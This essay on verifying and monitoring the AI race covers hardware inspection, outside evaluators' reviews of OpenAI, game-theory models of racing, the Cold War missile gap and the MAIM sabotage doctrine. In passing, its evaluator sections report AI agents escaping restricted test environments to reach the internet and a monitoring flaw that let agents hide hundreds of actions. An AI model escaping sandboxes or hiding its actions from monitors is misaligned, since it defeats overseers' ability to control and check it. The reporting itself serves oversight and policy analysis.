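A network tap installed for verification could also be used to steal a rival's data, and a hidden switch in the equipment could shut the data centre down. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on simple designs, publish them, scan the finished devices, take some apart at random and keep the devices off the internet. They accept that all this would be difficult. They also warn against chips that work only with permission, because whoever grants the permission could abuse that power, and suggest requiring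 several parties to approve any shutdown.

Recent experience at OpenAI supports the doubts about security. Before it resumed training, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune reported that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. Both proposals rely on isolated computers and trustworthy logs, which a state could try to defeat with similar agents. Defenders can also use agents to find flaws first, as OpenAI did, and the company says it has fixed the ones they found. Still, a verification system designed in 2023 or 2025 to resist human hackers would need testing against AI agents.

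Baker and colleagues would use verification to watch the most advanced systems, so that others have time to prepare before the same abilities become cheap. They do not expect it to hold back any given level of ability forever, because chips and training methods keep improving. Gaining time to prepare is a more modest and more realistic aim than permanently banning a dangerous model.

### Outside evaluators in 2026

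In 2026, companies began giving outsiders access, though not to inspect chips. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risk of AI agents inside these companies acting against their developers' wishes. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions.

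The summer review at OpenAI went further. The two researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

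OpenAI protected its secrets with measures similar to those proposed by Shavit and Baker's group. The researchers had an escort on site and used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive material. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. They expect future reviews to be more open, but AI companies fear that evaluators could take what they learn to a rival.

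In September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators access similar to that of OpenAI's own employees, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report. OpenAI has also committed to slowing or stopping development of systems it can't make sufficiently safe, and cites the August pause as an example. OpenAI decides for itself when this applies, so the commitment would be more convincing if evaluators could confirm that a pause had happened.

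An evaluator with an employee's access could probably have confirmed both the pause in September and the restart in October. Companies keep lists of the jobs running on their chips, and the evaluator could have checked those lists without warning and published the findings. OpenAI would not have had to reveal how it trains its models. This would be good enough for the American public, if people trust the evaluators, but probably not for the Chinese government. To deceive a rival state, a company could show the evaluator a false list, and a state that suspected this would still want records from the chips or from sensors that the company couldn't alter.

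## Whether knowing a rival's position makes a race safer

Better monitoring, whether by satellites or by inspectors inside data centres, would give rival developers and governments more information about each other, which could make them more careful or less. A developer that learned it was far ahead could slow down without losing its lead, but one that learned a rival was close behind might cut its safety work to stay in front.

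### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

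A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity on a scale from 0 to 1. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability usually decides the race, because a team can gain at most one point by skimping on safety.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. For two teams, the winner's safety (never more than 1) is:

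- μ ÷ 2e with no information, when teams don't know even their own capability
- x ÷ (1 + e) with private information, when each team knows only its own
- lead ÷ e with public information, when each team knows both capabilities

In the public case with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake, the rival would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would make its expected payoff from winning slightly less than 0.2. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake.

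More information can raise or lower the risk in a particular race. Suppose enmity is 1, μ is 2 and the leader's capability is 1.2. With private information, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 whatever the rival's capability, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. With public information, the risk rises to 80% if the rival's capability is 1.0 and falls to zero if it is 0.2. The table averages the risk over all possible pairs of teams.

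| Enmity | μ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Learning their own capability never makes the teams safer. The effect of then learning the rival's depends on μ and enmity. At an enmity of 1, it makes no difference up to a μ of 1 and raises the risk above that. At lower enmity, it reduces the risk when μ is small and raises it when μ is large. For enmities up to about 0.62, the change comes at

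μ = [(1 + e)² + e²] ÷ 3e,

which is 1.67 for an enmity of 0.5. For enmities between 0.62 and 1, it comes somewhere between 1.62 and 1.

With private information, only weak teams skimp on safety, so the risk is high only if both teams are weak, which quickly becomes rare as μ grows. With public information, two strong teams also skimp if they are close in strength.

The no-information case was more realistic in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build, as Armstrong and colleagues pointed out. Leading developers now have a good idea of what their own systems can do, so the relevant comparison for monitoring is between private and public information.

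### How much a small lead is worth

The 2013 model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins, even by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this with a probability:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−m × lead in score)]

They call m the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, the result is a coin toss, and as m grows the model approaches the 2013 one. This is the assumption that changes the answer. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. (They print a cube in place of the first square in the condition for μ above, but the 2013 formulas give a square.)

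In the model, two states that know they are equally capable each choose a safety level of 2 ÷ (m × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. The table uses an enmity of 1.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Safety of equal rivals | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.4 | 60% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 50 | 99% | 0.04 | 96% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues plot an example with a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, in which public information becomes the more dangerous kind at an m of about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time, so openness can backfire even when the race isn't extremely decisive.

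It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is, that is, how much a small lead determines who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology refines an existing one, as most new language models do. But rivals have repeatedly caught up within months, so small leads have not yet decided the race. They might if AI took over AI research and the leader's advantage compounded.

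Learning that a rival is far ahead may not make the laggard more cautious. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard holds off using a risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people often chose the faster, unsafe option even when it carried the greatest risk to themselves.

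Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is more dangerous when the losing side also runs dangerous tests along the way, because each side then bears only part of the blame for a disaster and invests less in safety. This holds no matter how much the rivals know about each other.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting about his missile factories. The Soviet Union had exaggerated its strength before. At a 1955 air show it flew the same bombers past foreign observers repeatedly, according to the historian Tim Naftali in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

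In February 1960 American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*. By August they still could not positively identify an operational launch site away from the test range. They relied partly on what they thought Soviet leaders wanted and could build, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. The Army's intelligence chief correctly objected that much of the direct evidence was negative and that setting it aside led to overestimates.

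The next table compares the main estimates with those of the Air Force, which dissented each time. The August 1960 figures for 1961 are from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The later rows come from the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

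| Date of estimate | Launchers in 1961: main | Air Force | Launchers in mid-1963: main | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | about 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |

The true number in 1961 was four, according to Fred Kaplan, a journalist who has written a history of nuclear strategy. The United States had about 40.

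In June the agencies still had no confirmed site beyond the test range, and they based their figure on a sense of the programme's pace and a guess at what they had missed. By September they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They had identified the first launch complexes in the field and found that many suspected places had none. Kaplan credits the U-2 spy plane and then satellites. The CIA (1975) also credits secret agents and intercepted communications.

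The new evidence was less comforting for Western Europe. It firmly supported the earlier estimate that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of European targets.

Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, told WGBH that he and his superior, Robert McNamara, had concluded by February or March 1961 that the missile gap was in America's favour. In October he said publicly that the United States could retaliate after a Soviet attack with at least as much force as the Soviets could deliver in a first strike. In the same speech, quoted in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he announced faster deliveries of Polaris missile submarines and more capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs.

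The United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. The Soviet force also grew, to an estimated 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964, according to the State Department. The September 1961 estimate had already forecast a Soviet build-up, so Gilpatric's speech need not have caused it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race to show how hidden capabilities make a race more dangerous. The false belief helps explain why the American build-up began. But the United States built most of its thousand missiles after the government knew the truth, so better information wasn't enough to end the race, though it may have kept it smaller. In June 1961 the Air Force forecast about 850 Soviet launchers for mid-1964, roughly four times the later estimate, and a president who believed that forecast might have built even more.

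Photographs could show how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but not how many it intended to build. American agencies still expected it to want several hundred. President Kennedy had said he wanted to "err on the side of security" in an age of uncertainty, and the Air Force wanted to protect its budget.

Being seen also put the weaker side at a disadvantage. Naftali says the Soviets bluffed because they knew they were behind and feared that the United States would take advantage. Gilpatric said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986) that one aim of his speech was to influence Moscow in the dispute over access to Berlin. A country with far less AI compute than its rival has a similar reason to refuse monitoring.

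Secret intelligence was of little use in public debate. The National Park Service says the Eisenhower administration could not rebut the missile gap in the 1960 election without revealing how it spied. That account somewhat overstates what the administration could prove, given the estimates it was receiving that year. Still, a government can't reassure voters with photographs it keeps secret. Commercial satellite images avoid this problem because they can be published.

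### Restraint that others can see

The main argument for monitoring is that neither side will hold back if it suspects the other of racing in secret. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls a treaty without verification "toothless" for this reason. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to approach a safety threshold, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust and agreements.

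Seeing a rival's restraint isn't always enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so a side that saw its rival hold back would simply race ahead. Monitoring helps if the rival can respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each month of joint restraint is worth 3 to each side and each month of joint racing is worth 1, while a side racing alone gets 5. Over two years, restraint is worth 72. If the rival detects cheating after L months and starts racing too, the cheat gets

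5 × L + 1 × (24 − L).

That is 36 if detection takes three months, 72 if it takes twelve and 96 if it takes eighteen. In this example, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than a year.

This calculation assumes that nobody has won the race by the time the rival finds out. If three months of secret work could win it, the threat to respond after six months would deter nobody. Slow monitoring is therefore least useful in a highly decisive race, which is also where openness is most dangerous in the models.

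*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing is against a country's own interest because of the danger it creates and the racing it provokes in others. If rival governments accepted this argument, each would prefer to hold back as long as the other did, so reliable evidence of the other's restraint would be much more useful.

### Choosing targets

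*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes a use for monitoring that needs no treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to win lasting dominance or to lose control of its AI. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would start with espionage, then secretly corrupt a model's training or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power, and finally use missiles.

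Under this scheme, satellite images of data centres help with both deterrence and targeting. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a giant government AI project would be easy to see from space and vulnerable to attack, and that building it underground would take three to five times as long. They want states to accept inspections so that rivals don't attack sites that only serve consumers, and to build large data centres far from cities in case one is attacked.

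*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the stand-off is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Satellites are poor at showing this work, because even a clear picture of a data centre can't reveal how close a model is to being dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if covert sabotage stopped working, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be unstable.

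The missile gap suggests that overestimating a rival is also dangerous. In 1960 the Air Force overestimated the Soviet missile force of 1961 by a factor of fifty, and the United States responded by building missiles. Under MAIM, a state that overestimated its rival's AI by a similar factor would have a reason to attack. Better monitoring would make that mistake less likely, but would also make a deliberate attack easier to plan.

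Knowing when a rival will finish may matter as much as knowing where its data centres are. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe (2016) in which a state decides whether to attack a rival that is developing weapons. In the model, the estimated time until the rival finishes predicts war better than the existence of the programme does. If AI were similar, a forecast that a rival's decisive training run would end in March could be more likely to provoke an attack than a photograph of its data centre.

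Keeping satellite pictures of large sites from the public would hide little from states that have their own satellites. Limiting what inspectors pass on would make more sense. If inspectors reported only whether a site had kept to the rules, as some verification proposals envisage, each side could see that the other was holding back without learning how close it was or which building to attack.
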